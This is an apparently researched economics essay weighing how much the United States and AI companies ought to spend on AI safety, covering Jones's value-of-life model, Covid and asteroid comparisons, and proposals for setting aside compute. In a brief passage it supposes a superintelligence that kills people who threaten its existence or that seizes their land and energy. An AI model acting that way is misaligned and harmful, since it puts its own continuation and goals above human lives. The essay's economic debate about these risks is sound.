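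After this correction, one version of the model supports spending $56 billion a year and the other supports no spending, though both start from a 1% risk. The difference comes from how much the first dollars achieve in each version. With a constant elasticity, a small budget is very productive because the best projects are funded first, as in the logarithmic formula for neglected problems. In the calibrated version, the first billion dollars achieves hardly more than the hundredth billion.

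Nobody has evidence about what spending a year's GDP would do for AI safety, so asking what the next few billion dollars would do is more useful. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. An extra $1 billion is therefore worth spending if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 3.4 million. To be worth its cost, a program of $10 billion a year for ten years has to lower that chance by about 0.003 percentage points, which is 0.3% of a 1% risk.

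That bar is low enough that anyone who accepts the 1% and thinks $100 billion of research, testing and security would reduce the danger by even a hundredth should support the program. But nobody can measure such a small change in the probability of something that has never happened. A skeptic who thinks the money would achieve nothing may be wrong, but Jones's effectiveness figure can't show that because it is a guess. This objection can overturn the case for spending as well as change the amount.

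The size of the risk matters just as much. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is about 0.05% per decade if the danger is spread evenly. The same $100 billion would then have to remove about 6% of the decade's risk to be worth spending, which is much harder to assume. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes a more basic objection, that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence will harm people.

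The economist Joshua Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, gives a reason to doubt that assumption. He argues that a superintelligence would kill people only if they threatened its existence, and that people won't threaten something so valuable to them. If he is right, there is little risk for safety spending to reduce. However, a superintelligence that wanted the land and energy people use could be dangerous even if no one threatened it.

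### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones begins his argument with the pandemic. Covid-19 killed about 0.3% of Americans, and the country lost nearly 4% of GDP as people stayed home and businesses closed. He reasons that if people gave up that much over a 0.3% risk, they should be willing to give up a similar amount to reduce the risk from AI, which many experts consider at least as dangerous.

The pandemic figures of 4% of GDP for a 0.3% risk scale up to 13% of one year's GDP for a 1% risk from AI, or 1.3% a year for a decade. This assumes that spending on AI safety would reduce risk as effectively as staying home did. It also counts all of the 4% as spending on safety, although some of it was damage from the pandemic. Jones himself says there is little sense that 4% was the right amount. In an earlier study, he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that Americans would have given up 28%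 of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, in his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, adds that Covid-19 clearly killed people and had well-defined costs, while the AI risk is more speculative and it is less clear what would count as an investment against it. People who stayed home during the pandemic also protected themselves first, whereas someone who pays for AI safety protects everyone on Earth equally, including people who pay nothing.

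These are good reasons not to take a number from the pandemic. They don't affect the rest of Jones's argument, because his equations use the value of a life, not the Covid figure.

### Valuing everyone at once

A more serious question is whether the $10 million figure applies to extinction. It comes from small risks to individuals, such as car crashes, and Jones assumes that the loss from human extinction equals the sum of the individual losses. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), the economist Judith Chevalier tested this assumption against an asteroid strike, a danger that governments already spend money on.

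The United States began serious work on deflecting asteroids in 2015, and in 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed the path of a harmless one. Chevalier puts the annual chance of a strike that devastates the country at 2.4 in a million and guesses that the American program has halved it, which lowers the risk over ten years by 12 in a million. A generous estimate of the program's total spending is $3 billion. Dividing that by 340 million people and then by the reduction in risk gives a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that she takes as Jones's benchmark over the same ten years.

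Her figure is probably somewhat too low, because about two fifths of the risk she counts comes from smaller asteroids that would destroy only a city. Excluding them raises it to about $1.2 million, still far less than $7.5 million. Americans also don't seem indifferent to the danger. In a 2023 Pew survey, 60% wanted asteroid defense to be NASA's top priority, and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it.

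The asteroid budget shows what governments have paid, which may be much less than they should. Chevalier suggests that voters may struggle to judge spending on improbable disasters. If so, the budget is a mistake and a poor guide to AI. If people do value lives a tenth as much when everyone is at risk, the $100 billion program would have to remove about 3% of a 1% risk, instead of 0.3% of it. This objection doesn't settle the answer alone, but combined with a low estimate of the risk, it could easily rule the program out.

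Preventing extinction may also be worth more than the sum of the deaths avoided. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) points out that people may accept a risk to themselves more readily than the same risk to humanity, because their children and relatives normally outlive them. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), by the same economists, describes an opposite effect. If people believe that humanity may die out anyway, they value the future less and have less reason to protect it. For someone who has 40 years left to live and discounts the future by 1% a year, adding a 1% annual risk of extinction from other causes lowers the present value of those years by about a sixth. That changes the best amount to spend but is unlikely to reverse the conclusion.

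Spending on asteroids also shows how countries leave others to pay. The European Space Agency spent about $398 million on a follow-up mission, and hardly any other government spends a meaningful amount. Chevalier expects this to be worse with AI, because a country that slows its own companies for the sake of safety gives others a chance to overtake them. Free-riding reduces how much each country will choose to spend, but not how much it would be worth the world spending together.

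### When AI also saves lives

Safety spending would be less worthwhile if it delayed something that keeps people alive. Jones examined this trade-off in an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), and summarized it in slides from August 2025. The paper considers an AI that would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everybody. People who value each doubling of their consumption equally should accept a 33% chance of extinction. People for whom extra consumption loses its value faster should accept 2% at most, because the extra consumption is worth too little to them to justify a larger risk of death.

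If AI also halved the death rate, even these cautious people should accept a risk of about 25%, because they would be exchanging one way of dying for another and would care only about their total chance of death. An extension of *The AI Dilemma*, written for non-economists, adds economic growth that doesn't depend on advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting large risks.

Growiec and Prettner find the same sensitivity in their model. With 30% annual growth and a 3% discount rate, people should accept at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction if extra consumption loses value at the rate Growiec and Prettner consider realistic. If it loses value at the slower rate that allows a 33% risk in Jones's paper, the maximum is 45%.

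Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much people would give up to avoid the risk. Even with the slower rate, people would give up at least 10% of their consumption every year to avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance fifty years later. They would give up 87.5% to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. These figures are less outlandish than they look, because in an economy growing by 30% a year, a person who gave up 87.5% would be back at today's standard of living in about eight years. But the figures assume that the sacrifice would be certain to remove the risk, which nobody can guarantee. Growiec and Prettner conclude that society spends far too little on safety, which is plausible, but they leave out how much the spending would reduce the risk.

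The prospect of cures from AI strengthens the case for safety research that doesn't slow AI down, because it makes surviving more valuable, but it weakens the case for a pause, because people would die waiting for the cures. About 0.9% of Americans die each year, so if AI would halve that, a one-year delay would lead to deaths equal to about 0.45% of the population. To save as many lives as it lost, a pause would have to lower the chance of extinction by a similar amount. The reduction could be smaller if we count years of life instead, since most of the people who die are old. Someone who accepts Jones's 1% could therefore oppose a pause and still support a large research budget.

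### Finding good uses for the money

Lashkari doubts that safety spending can easily be separated from slowing AI, since most proposals for reducing the danger also affect how AI develops. Gans goes further, saying that the only known way to reduce the danger is to slow progress dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. That seems too strong, since better security and monitoring would have helped against the break-ins of 2026 without stopping anyone from training a model. But if Gans is right, a larger research budget would accomplish little, and the main sacrifice for safety would be the benefits lost through delay.

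Even supporters would struggle to find good uses for 1% of GDP, or $310 billion. *Future-proofing*, DT Next's reprint of a New York Times column, notes that Jones doesn't suggest how to spend it, and suggests the money might go to salaries for computer scientists, lawyers and diplomats, and to a great deal of computing power. At $1 million per person, $310 billion would pay for 310,000 people, but the field has at most a few thousand. If the field started at $2.5 billion and doubled its useful spending every year, it would take seven years to reach $310 billion.

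This affects how much to spend and how quickly much more than whether to increase spending. A field that can't use $310 billion may still be able to use $10 billion. In his August slides, Jones called it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, and listed which measures would work as an open question. He also suggested taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. As a rough guide, a 10% tax on all of the $650 billion that four technology companies planned to invest in 2026 would raise $65 billion.

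### A third of the research budget

Other proposals start from what AI companies spend instead of the value of a life. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, first posted in 2023 and published in *Science* in 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use, which they described as comparable to spending on capabilities. Unlike Jones, they did not derive the figure from an estimate of the risk. An advantage of setting a share is that safety spending rises automatically as companies spend more on making AI powerful.

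There is no sign that any leading company has come close to the proposed share. OpenAI reportedly never kept its 2023 promise to devote a fifth of its computing power to work on superintelligence, and the 3.4% of staff that Olson counted as working on safety is about a tenth of the proposed share. Companies don't publish their safety budgets, so outsiders can't check the proportion directly.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written in the summer of 2026, proposes requiring companies to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety research, about 5% at first and perhaps 25% later. To stop companies from passing off ordinary research as safety research, it would make them publish the results and most of the code, so any advance in capabilities would help their competitors too. But a company might keep its best systems out of experiments it has to publish,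 which would make the research less useful.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares two sources of computing power for safety research: customers and capabilities research. In the reference case, a company uses 50% of its computing power for capabilities, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. Taking power from capabilities research delays both better models and the moment when the research computers become free to serve customers. It is therefore better to take the power from customers if they can use those computers as soon as the research is finished. Otherwise, some should come from capabilities research too. When customers give up 11.5% of their services during the most dangerous period, the chance of catastrophe in the model falls from 75% to 51% or, with a lower starting risk, from 25% to 14%. Gan takes the 75% from the AI Futures Project's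 scenario and assumes that safety research works, so these results aren't evidence that it does.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. A 5% minimum would be $2.5 billion, about what the world will spend on AI safety this year. If 55% of the computing goes to research, as in Gan's reference case, a third of the research share would be about $9 billion.

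| Yardstick | Billion dollars a year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| US asteroid defense, 2025 | 0.3 | 0.001% |
| AI safety worldwide, 2026 | 2 to 2.7 | under 0.01% |
| A third of research computing at five companies of OpenAI's size | 46 | 0.15% |
| Jones's simple calculation, with ten years of costs | 56 | 0.18% |
| Jones's August 2025 figure | 100 | 0.33% |
| US spending to limit climate change | 190 to 370 | 0.6% to 1.2% |
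| Jones's published baseline | 4,900 | 15.8% |

The climate figure Lashkari cites shows that a rich country can spend around 1% of GDP on a long-term danger. But climate spending also buys useful things, such as power stations, that engineers already know how to build. Safety researchers have fewer proven methods, so a budget of tens of billions is easier to defend than one of hundreds of billions. The smaller budget would still be at least several times today's total, and a government could raise it in stages and stop if the extra money no longer produced useful work.
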